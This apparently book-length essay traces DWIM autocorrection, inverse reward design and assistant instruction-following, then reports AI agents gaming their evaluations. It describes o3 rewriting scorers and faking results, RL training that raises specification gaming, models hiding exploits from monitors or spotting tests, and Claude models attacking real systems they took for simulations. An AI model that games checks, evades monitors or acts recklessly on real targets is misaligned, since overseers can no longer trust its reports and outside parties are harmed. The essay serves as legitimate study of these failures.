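The authors admitted one exception, which was that a mistaken correction might start a destructive computation and destroy information before the user could interrupt. They added that they had "not yet had such an incident occur".

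### "Do What Teitelman Means"

Critics complained that DWIM was tuned to Teitelman's own typing mistakes. *Evolution of Lisp*, by Gabriel and Steele, reports the nickname "Do What Teitelman Means" but leaves open whether the critics were right. Many of them preferred MacLisp, a rival version of Lisp, and joked that MacLisp followed the principle "Don't Do What I Didn't Mean".

The complaint was partly justified. Teitelman had the idea while struggling with his own teletype, and some of DWIM's corrections for typing errors assumed a particular keyboard layout. On the early teletypes the left bracket was above the 8, so DWIM treated a stray 8 as a possible bracket. According to Gabriel and Steele, DWIM had to change when keyboards with the bracket above the 9 became common. However, DWIM also searched a list of functions that each user often called, so its guesses did depend on who was typing.

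A more serious complaint comes from a story in *The Jargon File*, a dictionary of programmers' slang. In the later editions, Teitelman has added DWIM to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, the company's research centre in Palo Alto. Another programmer wants to free some disk space and types "delete *$". The asterisk stands for any name, and the editor marks backup files with a dollar sign, so this should delete only the backups. DWIM reports that it has found no such files, interprets the command as "delete *", and begins deleting everything on the disk. The programmer stops it after losing about half a dozen files.

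The story is plausible but unconfirmed. It gives no date and does not name the victim. An early edition of *The Jargon File* defines DWIM as able to guess, "sometimes even correctly", what the user intended, but it does not include the story, which was added later.

A manual that Teitelman wrote at Xerox PARC in May 1983 supports the story's setting. It describes a command interpreter with optional error correction "similar to InterLisp's DWIM". Users could delete files with an asterisk pattern and could let the system correct some errors without asking them. The system also added a dollar sign to the name of an old session log when it started a new one. These features don't prove that the accident happened, but it could have happened on a system like this. The Interlisp manual's statement that no such incident had occurred doesn't contradict the story, because that manual describes a different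 program.

The story has also become more dramatic as people have retold it. In the forum post *A story about the history of IT I can't trace... Cite needed*, someone remembers it happening at MIT or Stanford, with different commands, and the user loses everything in his home directory.

If the incident happened as told, DWIM treated an empty result as evidence of a mistake and overrode an instruction that the user had meant exactly as he typed it. There was nothing for "delete *$" to delete, so the right response was to delete nothing. "Delete *" was a close match for a spelling corrector because it differs by only one character, but the two commands have very different effects.

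The 1983 manual describes a way to avoid this. A user could end a command with a special key to see what it would expand to before running it. In the manual's example, a command to delete "everything ending in .press" expands to a list of six files, which the user can then approve, edit or abandon.

### Treating the objective as evidence

A spelling corrector can compare a misspelled name with a list of correct ones, but someone who writes an objective for a robot has no such list, and a badly chosen objective runs without an error message. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for the robot to allow for errors in its objective. The paper observes that designers usually choose an objective that gives good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The objective is therefore evidence about what the designer wants, and how much it reveals depends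 on those situations.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the objective on terrain that contains only dirt and grass. The robot then operates somewhere that also has lava, which the designer never considered.

The method uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. The *reward* is the objective function that the robot maximises. Write *r̃* for the reward the designer wrote down, *r* for a candidate for what the designer really wants, and *M* for the training environment. Then

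P(*r* | *r̃*, *M*) ∝ P(*r*) × exp(β *U*(*r̃*, *r*)) / *Z*(*r*)

P(*r*) is the probability of the candidate *r* before anyone looks at the written reward. *U*(*r̃*, *r*) is how well a robot that follows *r̃* in the training environment performs when judged by *r*. β is how carefully the designer is assumed to have chosen *r̃*. At zero the choice is random, and at high values it is nearly always the best available. *Z*(*r*) is the sum of the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption behind this formula, which is that designers are likely to choose a reward if it leads to behaviour that is truly good in the training environment.

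A small made-up example illustrates the formula. Each square the robot crosses carries a penalty, and the reward is minus the total. The penalty for dirt is known to be 1. The true penalty for grass is either 1 or 3, and for lava it is either 1, if lava is harmless, or 100. That gives four candidate reward functions, equally likely at first, and the designer could have written any of them. The designer wrote 3 for grass and left lava at 1 only because that was the default.

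On the training map, the robot can reach the target by crossing six squares of dirt or four of grass. It takes the dirt route when the penalty for each square of grass is 3, and the grass route when the penalty is 1. Here, β is 1.

1. Suppose grass really costs 3. Writing 3 leads to a true cost of 6, and writing 1 leads to a true cost of 12. The designer would write 3 with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²), or 99.8 per cent.
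2. Suppose grass really costs 1. Writing 3 still leads to a true cost of 6, but writing 1 leads to a cost of only 4. The designer would write 3 with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or 11.9 per cent.
3. The number written for lava makes no difference on a map without lava, so the designer is equally likely to write 1 or 100 whatever lava really costs.

| What the designer may really want | Before | After |
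|---|---|---|
| Grass 3, lava 1 | 25% | 45% |
| Grass 3, lava 100 | 25% | 45% |
| Grass 1, lava 1 | 25% | 5% |
| Grass 1, lava 100 | 25% | 5% |

The robot now assigns a fairly high probability to the designer disliking grass. It still puts the chance that lava is terrible at 50 per cent, although the designer gave lava the same penalty as dirt.

On the new map, the short route has two squares of dirt and two of lava, and the detour has ten squares of dirt. A literal robot gives the short route a penalty of 4 and the detour a penalty of 10, so it walks into the lava. A robot that uses the table calculates that the short route's penalty is either 4 or 202, which averages 103, so it takes the detour.

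If the training map had contained this choice, the robot could have concluded from the same reward that lava was harmless, and taken the short route. A designer who wanted the robot to avoid lava would be unlikely to choose a reward that sent it straight in.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the robot began by giving lava only a 1 per cent chance of being terrible, the short route would have an average penalty of about 6 and the robot would take it. The break-even point is about 3 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan cautiously instead of going by the average. One way is to judge each route by the worst candidate that is still plausible. Their experiments suggested that the method reduces harmful side effects and reward hacking, another name for specification gaming.

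A cautious robot will sometimes take detours it doesn't need. Suppose the "lava" at the new site is red paint, and the designer knew this and wrote 1 on purpose. The robot will still take the detour every time, because on the training map a deliberate 1 looks exactly like one left by oversight. This is the same error as in the file-deletion story, but here it results in six extra squares of travel rather than lost files.

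The method also depends on having some candidates that take the type of ground into account. If they all ignore it, the robot has no reason to be uncertain about lava. The method helps more with omissions than with bad data. Dantzig's nutritional requirements assumed ordinary meals, so a program using this method might have worked out that the lack of a salt limit did not make 200 bouillon cubes acceptable. It would have had much more trouble with the wrong figure for vinegar.

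A system can also ask the designer what they meant. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the system asks the designer to compare several possible rewards at a time, choosing the questions whose answers should reveal most. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar pattern, in which the system starts with an ordinary reward and then asks about the situations it is most uncertain about. It adds that such systems need better ways of explaining their uncertainty to people. For example, a designer who could easily answer a question about lava may not understand one about two lists of numbers.

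### What developers ask of current assistants

Today's assistants don't work through this formula when somebody asks them to shorten a letter. The language models behind them have learned what requests usually mean, partly from people's ratings of their answers, so they have much of the background knowledge that Grice thought a listener needs. Developers set policies for how the models should use that knowledge, and two have published theirs.

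In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI wants its models to respect both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, taking into account its context and the likely intention behind it. They should address what the user has implied, within reason, but not overstep. When a request is still ambiguous, the model should if possible give an answer that works under several readings, state what it has assumed, and ask for clarification if necessary. OpenAI wants it to ask for confirmation more readily when an action could have serious side effects.

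Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. For example, someone who asks for a letter to be cut to one page has given an instruction about length. Their underlying goal may be to get a refund, and their unstated standards include keeping the letter in the same language and not inventing a receipt. The constitution also mentions people's right to make decisions within their own purview, so an assistant that thinks two pages would work better may say so, but should still deliver one.

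The two documents agree on most of this and differ more in their structure. OpenAI ranks instructions by who gave them and provides many worked examples, while Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement. Neither approach settles the hard cases, because the model must also interpret terms such as "too liberally" and "overstep".

### Why some users want a more literal model

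Developers have also made some models more literal. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1 that the model followed instructions more closely and literally than earlier models, which had tended to infer intentions more freely. Prompts that relied on those inferences might therefore need rewriting. OpenAI presented the greater literalness as an advantage because, it said, one clear sentence was nearly always enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

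Anthropic gave similar advice about its Claude 4 models the following month. It had trained them to follow instructions more precisely, and customers who wanted them to go "above and beyond" as earlier models had might have to ask for it. It later pointed out that a model asked to "suggest some changes" may only suggest them, even if the user wanted them made. It offered programmers two standard paragraphs, one for telling the model to act by default and one for telling it to wait until asked.

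A person chatting with an assistant might find a literal model irritating, but it makes more sense for a company that has put a prompt into a product and sends it a million times a day. The company can test the model, find what the prompt left out, and add it once. If the model guesses instead, the guess may be right in the test and different next week, and the company may not know it was relying on a guess. The MacLisp programmers had wanted similarly literal behaviour.

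However, careless instructions do more harm when a model follows instructions precisely. OpenAI's August 2025 guide to GPT-5 warned that contradictory prompts could impair GPT-5 more than other models, because it would put effort into reconciling them. In one of the guide's examples, a medical scheduling assistant must never book an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, but must also give urgent cases the earliest slot without contacting the patient. Whoever writes such a prompt has to decide which rule takes priority, and a model that picked one without saying so would hide the conflict.

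### How well models notice what is missing

In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Yang and colleagues removed requirements from prompts and found that models still met them about 41 per cent of the time. But when the model or the wording of the prompt changed, behaviour was twice as likely to get worse if the prompt had left requirements out, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20 per cent. Adding every requirement to the prompt did not reliably solve the problem, because models had trouble following many at once.

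In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested software-repair agents on real bug reports that had been shortened to leave out important details. The agents could question a simulated user who had the full report. They were bad at telling complete reports from incomplete ones, and by default tended to proceed without asking. When they did ask, they got useful information, and in the best case they solved 74 per cent more problems than without asking. This is probably close to the most that questions could achieve, because a simulated user is always available and never gets annoyed.

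In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems that each lacked exactly one necessary fact, and had them choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50 per cent of the time in logic and planning. Models could not always identify what was missing from a problem, even when they could solve the complete version.

All three experiments used models that are now well out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. The difficulty they found is more lasting. When an assistant fills a gap with a reasonable guess, no error message alerts the assistant or the user.

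### When to ask

A literal system fails whenever its user leaves something out, but it fails in the same way each time, so the user can learn to predict it. A system that infers what was meant repairs many omissions without anybody noticing. But it also gets wrong some instructions that a literal system would have got right, particularly unusual ones, because they look like mistakes. For example, a spelling corrector can change a misspelling that an editor wants to keep in a quotation. As the system gets better at guessing, these errors become rarer and the user is less likely to look out for them.

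Asking avoids both kinds of error but takes up the user's time. As a rough rule, if the answer would settle the matter, a question is worth asking when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the system's best guess is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the cost of the question. Suppose a question costs the user one minute:

| Request | Chance the guess is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Ask? |
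|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a word for "happy" | 30% | 1 minute | 0.3 minutes | No |
| Draft a ten-page report | 10% | 60 minutes | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Delete old files | 1% | 40 hours | 24 minutes | Yes |

(The numbers are invented.) A question is most useful in the last case, even though the system is most confident in its guess there. An assistant that asks only when it is unsure would get this case wrong, as would a spelling corrector that relies on how closely two commands resemble each other.

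A question is more disruptive when the user has left an agent running overnight, since the work may stop until morning. Questions also cause more trouble as they become more frequent, because people who have to approve everything soon approve things without reading them. CAUTIOUS mode had a similar problem, as it usually treated a long enough silence as approval. That is fine for correcting a misspelled function name, but not for deleting a disk.

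Reducing *L* often takes less effort than asking. Teitelman's system could undo many operations, even out of order, and this did more to make DWIM's guesses tolerable than any improvement in the guessing. An assistant can similarly work on a copy, move files to a folder instead of deleting them, or do the part of the job that is the same under every reading. It can also state its assumption at the top of the answer, where a user can correct it in a few seconds. In the deletion story, DWIM did announce its assumption, but it didn't wait for a reply. The rule also still depends on *p*, which the system has to estimate itself.

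## AI agents that know what was meant and do otherwise

Better guesses and well-timed questions help a system work out what its user wants, but this does not help the user if the system then does something else. People argued for years about whether an intelligent machine could behave this way before there was one to test.

### The burning building and the dopamine drip

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines a person in a wheelchair whose mother is inside a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The device doesn't understand English, so the user specifies that the mother should end up as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls out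 of a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe if it contains less than "an entire human morality", because whatever the user leaves out may be what matters.

One reader pointed out that the pump is less dangerous than the story suggests. It resets time at random, so it favours outcomes that were already likely. Suppose a firefighter has a one in ten chance of carrying the mother 50 metres away, and an explosion has a one in a million chance of throwing her 100 metres. If the pump accepts the first outcome half the time and the second every time, the rescue is still 50,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes more likely only if the pump accepts it more than 100,000 times as readily as the rescue. The harm therefore depends on how strongly the pump selects for distance, as well as on the choice of distance as the goal.

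The Outcome Pump has no understanding, so the story can't show what an intelligent machine would do. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 complaining that people had misread the story as a claim that a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, would struggle to understand human values. He had meant that human values are complicated, and that someone would have to build all of that complexity into the AI's goals.

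Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, thought such stories made no sense once the machine was intelligent. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, took his title from a scenario in which an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure puts everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The AI is supposed to be so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
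2. A system that intelligent knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut long searches short.
3. Its programmers tell it that the drip is not what they meant, which is strong evidence that its reasoning did go wrong.
4. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond doubt. Loosemore called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
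5. No coherent system can believe both that it is fallible and that its conclusions are beyond doubt, so the scenario contradicts itself.

He expected that even a badly designed machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

Rob Bensinger had replied to an earlier version of this argument in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its programmers wanted, perhaps better than they did, but argued that this knowledge would not change its goals. It could know that its programmers wished they had written a different goal and still pursue the one they had written. To give it the goal of doing what they mean, programmers would have to build that goal into an early version, which may not be intelligent enough to understand the phrase. They could not ask the finished superintelligence for help, because it would not exist yet.

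The weak point in Loosemore's argument is the third step, because "gone wrong" can mean two things. A machine can hold a false belief, which evidence can correct, or it can have a goal that its makers regret. If the goal is to maximise some number, the programmers' protest gives the machine evidence about the programmers but does not change the number. A comment in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of the paper, similarly argues that the AI would understand that its programmers now considered its goal a mistake, but would not care.

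Loosemore's argument is much stronger if the goal consists of words the machine has to interpret, such as "human happiness". The machine can misinterpret those words, and a protest from the people who chose them is excellent evidence that it has.

Loosemore and Yudkowsky also disagreed about *checking code*, which would compare the machine's motives with what its programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky liked the idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might rewire their brains to do so. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. Yudkowsky was discussing a score to maximise, while Loosemore was discussing a rule to consult the programmers first, which the rewiring would break.

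### What METR found

Language models made the question testable, because they can describe what a user wants in ordinary words. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported that agents from several developers were gaming its tests. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates what AI agents can do on their own. It gave its agents only the task, whereas Choi and colleagues had given their models a goal that conflicted with the user's request. Most of METR's examples came from o3, an OpenAI *reasoning model*, which is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing before answering.

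In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated and returned it, and also interfered with the timing. In another task, o3 changed what counted as equal so that any answer would match the correct one. In a third, it replaced the scorer with one that always gave full marks.

METR found gaming in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, and in about 30 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench problem, o3 eventually resorted to gaming in every run. METR suggested several reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to get round, and seeing it may also have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench problems may also have been harder, and METR ran o3 with different supporting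 software.

Both figures are probably too low. On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores. HCAST caps its scores, so there METR had another model flag suspicious runs. In both cases people then checked the runs by hand. When METR tried the two methods on the same runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one found three cases and the other four, with two in common. If the methods were independent, this would suggest about six cases in all (3 × 4 / 2), including one that both had missed. This estimate is very rough, and the true number is probably higher because cases that are hard for one method to spot are likely to be hard for the other too.

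METR also asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-processor task adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its actions had matched the user's wishes.

METR then added various instructions to the prompt for a task in which the agent had to speed up a program for training a language model. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. METR also presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 still gamed 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 50 to 85 per cent. METR cautioned that the story was rather contrived and that o3 could probably tell.

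People attempting METR's tasks can earn money for high scores, so they also have a reason to cheat, but METR knew of only one who had done anything similar. It added that people have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally use them.

### Why training might teach it

The program that played CoastRunners could not have learned from the game what a boat race is for, which explains why it ignored the point of the race. METR attributes o3's behaviour to reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever scores well. o3 earned no reward on METR's own tests, so if METR is right, it learned this behaviour during training.

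A made-up example shows how quickly such a habit could develop. Suppose a model initially games 1 per cent of its attempts at a task, and gaming always gets full marks. Each round of training makes honest and gamed attempts more or less common in proportion to how often each succeeds.

| Rounds of training | Gaming, if 20% of honest attempts succeed | Gaming, if 90% of honest attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
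| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 56% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 86% | 1.5% |

Gaming dominates within three rounds on the hard task but takes 44 rounds to pass half on the easy one. These numbers are the same whether or not the model knows what its developers wanted. Real training is more complicated, partly because developers also train models to follow instructions. METR thought its tests resembled training for high scores more than training to follow instructions.

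In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning has this effect. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its user wouldn't want. In one, a customer service agent can avoid bad ratings by not sending the feedback link to angry customers. In another, a model must summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and the scorer checks only that every summary exists and has the right format. A sales agent can reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. An email assistant can hide a colleague's suggestion that the user switch to a better assistant. Two coding settings each include a test that expects a wrong answer, and two multiple-choice settings offer high marks for a wrong or harmful choice.

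The researchers then compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was made by training the first further, partly with reinforcement learning. The second model gamed 32 to 170 per cent more often than the first. (An increase of 170 per cent would raise a rate of 10 per cent to 27 per cent.) DeepSeek's R1 gamed 56 per cent more often than V3, the model it came from. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models.

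On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43 per cent in the others. Coding problems are common in this kind of training, so the difference fits the explanation that models learn gaming on those problems and carry it over to similar tasks. Another explanation is that some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to game them. The researchers couldn't see how the leading commercial models were trained, so they couldn't tell how much of those models' gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning that training produces.

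*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes researchers who saw a model reason during training about how it would be graded, while the rate of successful gaming stayed very low. A model can apparently learn to think about how it will be graded without often gaming the grading successfully.

Learning to game tasks may also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to game its tasks, then trained it on some of the tasks that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to game them and also became badly misaligned in other ways. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues mention sabotage of code and of human oversight among the effects of training on scores that models can game. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes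 researchers who ran some of the same checks on their own model and found no such problems. The damage may therefore come from learning to game tasks, and reasoning about grades may be fairly harmless in a model that hasn't learned to do so.

### A misunderstanding, a game or a last resort

A model that games a test may have misunderstood it. This is plausible in the coding settings, where the model is told to pass the tests and passing an incorrect one is arguably obedience. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some of their settings may be ambiguous, but point out that in most of them at least one model rarely gamed, so the intention can't have been too unclear.

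Misunderstanding can't easily explain o3's ten answers of "no". On METR's behalf, OpenAI also searched o3's private reasoning with a classifier that METR had written, and METR read the passages that the classifier rated most suspicious. They contained explicit reasoning about gaming the task, much like what o3 had written in its answers. This is evidence against the possibility that o3 considered the user's intention only when METR asked about it.

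o3 may instead have treated the tests as a game in which finding a loophole is part of the fun, or at least part of the challenge. METR considered this possible, especially for cybersecurity tasks, where breaking into things is the point. A software engineer taking a course in AI safety later spent a week trying to reproduce METR's result on the task of speeding up a training program. The program's result had to stay almost the same, and o3 could achieve this without any training by copying the finished model. Another language model judged whether each run was honest:

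| Prompt | Gamed runs out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Original task | 10 |
| Original task plus a warning that cheating leads to disqualification | 3 |

o3 had sometimes written about a scoreboard or an automatic grader, which gave the engineer the idea for the warning. Three other changes didn't help. One added a sentence forbidding o3 to copy the finished model, another rewrote the instructions at length, and the third made the task sound like a request from a colleague who was going to lunch. The numbers are small, but a drop from ten to three is very unlikely to be chance.

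It is less clear why the warning worked. It may have clarified which moves the game allowed, but the sentence against copying had already prohibited the main exploit. The warning also changed the consequences of gaming. That suggests o3 responded to consequences more than to rules, as children do when they choose a loophole because it gets them into less trouble than refusing. This would also explain why METR's instruction not to cheat had so little effect.

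Lack of skill also plays a part. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven models maintain a computer system, giving each of them 400 tasks. They were mainly looking for attempts to gain power, which turned out to be rare, but they also recorded gaming:

| Model | Gaming | Highest share of tasks completed in any condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8.4% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 2.7% | 44% |
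| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 2.2% | 81% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0.5% | 43% |

GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns failing to set up a server and then deleted the test. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, could not build a piece of database software, so it read the test and wrote a fake program that gave the answers needed to pass. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on a difficult task after four or five turns. It never opened a test file and hardly ever gamed a task.

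A model that is failing at a task has a reason to game the scorer, but it must also persist and be capable enough to find a way. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, so it probably had less reason to game. A more capable model may game less because it can do the work, or more because it can exploit the scorer, and nobody can tell which from its general ability. Gaming was also only weakly linked to difficulty in these data. It rose from 1.9 per cent of the quickest tasks to 5 per cent of the longest, but there was no clear trend across all the tasks.

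These explanations can all be true at once. A model may fail at a task, suspect that the task is only a test, and fall back on a habit that training has rewarded.

### Giving models a way out

If models game tasks because they are stuck, letting them give up should reduce gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this in the three settings where full marks cannot be earned honestly, by telling models to skip any task they could not solve. The rate of made-up summaries of the missing article fell to 7 per cent for Grok 4 and below 3 per cent for every other model. Permission to give up helped less in the coding settings. Across the three settings, it greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but gaming by the other models stayed the same or rose slightly.

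The researchers also tried forbidding the specific exploit in all eight settings, for instance by telling the customer service agent not to choose who received the feedback link. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed to begin with. It almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell only a little in the coding ones. The researchers point out that this remedy would work less well in practice, because a user seldom knows in advance which exploit to forbid, just as George Dantzig did not know in advance which foods to exclude when he had a computer plan his diet.

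Every model tested at two levels of reasoning gamed more at the higher level, though for half of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as often without written reasoning as with it, so gaming does not consistently increase with reasoning.

Models have changed a great deal since then. Anthropic published figures for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 in its *system card*, the report that a developer issues about a model's abilities and risks. The summary *Reward Hacking* gives the rates of gaming on tasks that were impossible to do honestly:

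| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to game | Using a computer | Using a computer, told not to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | 24% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model gamed less in every column and responded much better to the instruction not to game. Opus 4.6 gamed the computer tasks more often after receiving that instruction, though this may be chance. These rates are far higher than the 2.2 per cent that Azarm and colleagues found for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic chose tasks in which gaming was the only way to succeed. They therefore don't show how often a model games in ordinary use.

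OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a larger improvement. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, did so 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

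This suggests that developers can train the behaviour away, at least in the form they test for. But a model can also behave well because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra suspected it was being tested more often than earlier models did. Transformer reports that Apollo told OpenAI that low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests therefore "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in its system card, and says that Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The company now runs automatic monitoring whenever outside users have Astra work with tools.

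### Penalties and better scorers

The most direct training remedy is to penalise the model whenever a monitor detects gaming. METR warned against relying on this. Because the model is penalised only when it is caught, training rewards it both for gaming less and for gaming in ways the monitor misses. OpenAI had already found that models trained this way sometimes kept cheating, but more cleverly.

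o3's gaming was at least easy to see. It usually described what it was doing, and its programs often failed in obvious ways. METR thought this openness valuable, and wrote that if such blatant cases stopped appearing, people should look harder before concluding that the problem had gone.

METR preferred to use the monitor's findings to repair the scorer. In the made-up example above, a repaired scorer gives no marks for gaming, so the model stops gaming without learning anything about monitors. Repairing the scorer takes more work, and it fixes only the exploits someone has found.

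Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list two other methods. Developers can give the scorer a detailed list of what a good answer contains, or they can change the training prompts. In one version of the second method, developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it later when nobody asks. A model that games the scorer because it was told to is following an instruction, so it has less reason to learn that it should game whenever it can.

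### Four simulations that were real

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

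Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly carried on with the task. One could still call this an honest mistake, since the models had permission to attack what they believed were imaginary targets, and the testers certainly made the first mistake. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything.

The testers' literal instruction was to attack whatever the test contained, but they obviously meant only expendable targets. A human security tester who noticed signs that a practice network belonged to a real company would stop and call someone, because asking is a small inconvenience compared with the possible damage.

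The incidents also weaken the defence that o3 was only playing a game. If a model behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real, its behaviour depends on how well it can tell whether a situation is real, and the people running it may not be able to tell either.

Loosemore thought it absurd that an intelligent system could reach a conclusion and then disregard evidence against it. The Claude models did something similar when they disregarded evidence against a premise, although the premise came from people they had reason to trust.

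### Knowing and caring after o3

Loosemore was right that capable machines would come to know what people mean, which Yudkowsky and Bensinger had not denied. But he also held that a machine that knew what people meant and acted against it would be incoherent, and o3 acted this way on at least one task and still functioned. He could reply that o3 was far from the general intelligence he had in mind and had no opportunity to redesign itself.

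His reassurance about design has also held up poorly. He blamed the scenarios on machines that reason by strict logic towards explicitly written goals. He expected much better behaviour from systems that combine many weak influences and take account of context, and he cited about seven billion human beings as working examples. Language models are much closer to this second kind, since they are neural networks without a written goal. In ordinary use they are about as sensitive to context as he hoped, but they still game tests.

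Bensinger's worry about a machine that pursues one fixed goal with everything it has doesn't fit o3 very well either. The model gamed fewer than one in a hundred runs on HCAST, openly described what it was doing, and mostly stopped when someone mentioned disqualification. Saying that it "didn't care" about the user's intention may credit it with more settled preferences than it had. A model can also fail to do what was asked without having a secret plan. For about a year, one user kept asking ChatGPT for a poem that did not rhyme. It nearly always produced rhymes, even though it could point them out afterwards, while an older and weaker model managed the task easily. The user blamed the later training, in which people rate a model's answers.

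Events have also weakened Bensinger's argument about timing. He thought that by the time an AI understood what its makers meant, it might be too powerful for them to correct. But language models learned to interpret instructions while they were still weak enough for developers to retrain, and developers can now use that ability in training. Some of Yudkowsky's readers go further and say that today's assistants already do what people mean as well as understand it. Yudkowsky answers that his argument was always about making much more capable systems care, and tests on o3 cannot settle that.

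To use a model's understanding in training, developers usually have one model judge whether another has done what the user wanted. METR notes that this gives the model being trained a new way to score well, by convincing the judge.

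## When people notice that a computed result is wrong

A person can also judge the result, but people don't always stop a badly wrong one before it does harm. Anne Dantzig laughed at 500 gallons of vinegar, whereas Geoffrey Chang's incorrect protein structures stood for five years. The Warsaw pilots could not stop the plane, although they noticed the problem within seconds. Many people assume that common sense will prevent such harm, and psychologists have tested this assumption by planting errors in computed results and counting how many people spot them.

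### How a plausibility check works

A plausibility check works only if the person has some expectation about the answer and, when the two disagree, suspects the computer instead of their own judgement. The expectation can come from several places:

- A rough estimate gives the expected size. A 15 per cent tip on a $21 bill is a tenth ($2.10) plus half of that ($1.05), so a display of 31.5 has a misplaced decimal point.
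- Some quantities have known limits. Two dates in the same century cannot be more than 100 years apart.
- Some results are physically impossible, such as a jar containing minus three grams of salt.
- Others are possible but too good. A fund that reports a profit every month for ten years may have a brilliant manager, but an auditor should still ask to see the accounts.

An estimate that is accurate to within 20 per cent cannot reveal an error of 15 per cent, so finding small errors usually requires a proper recalculation. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, cite earlier research in which students almost never made even a rough estimate before calculating. They therefore studied whether people notice a wrong answer when they have not set out to check it.

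### Calculators that gave false answers

LaCour and colleagues told 240 undergraduates that they were helping to test a tutoring program. For half of them, the on-screen calculator added 15 per cent to the answers to two of six problems. The researchers counted a student as suspicious if they retyped the problem or entered the right answer instead of the displayed one. Only four of the 120 students with the faulty calculator mentioned it when asked for feedback at the end.

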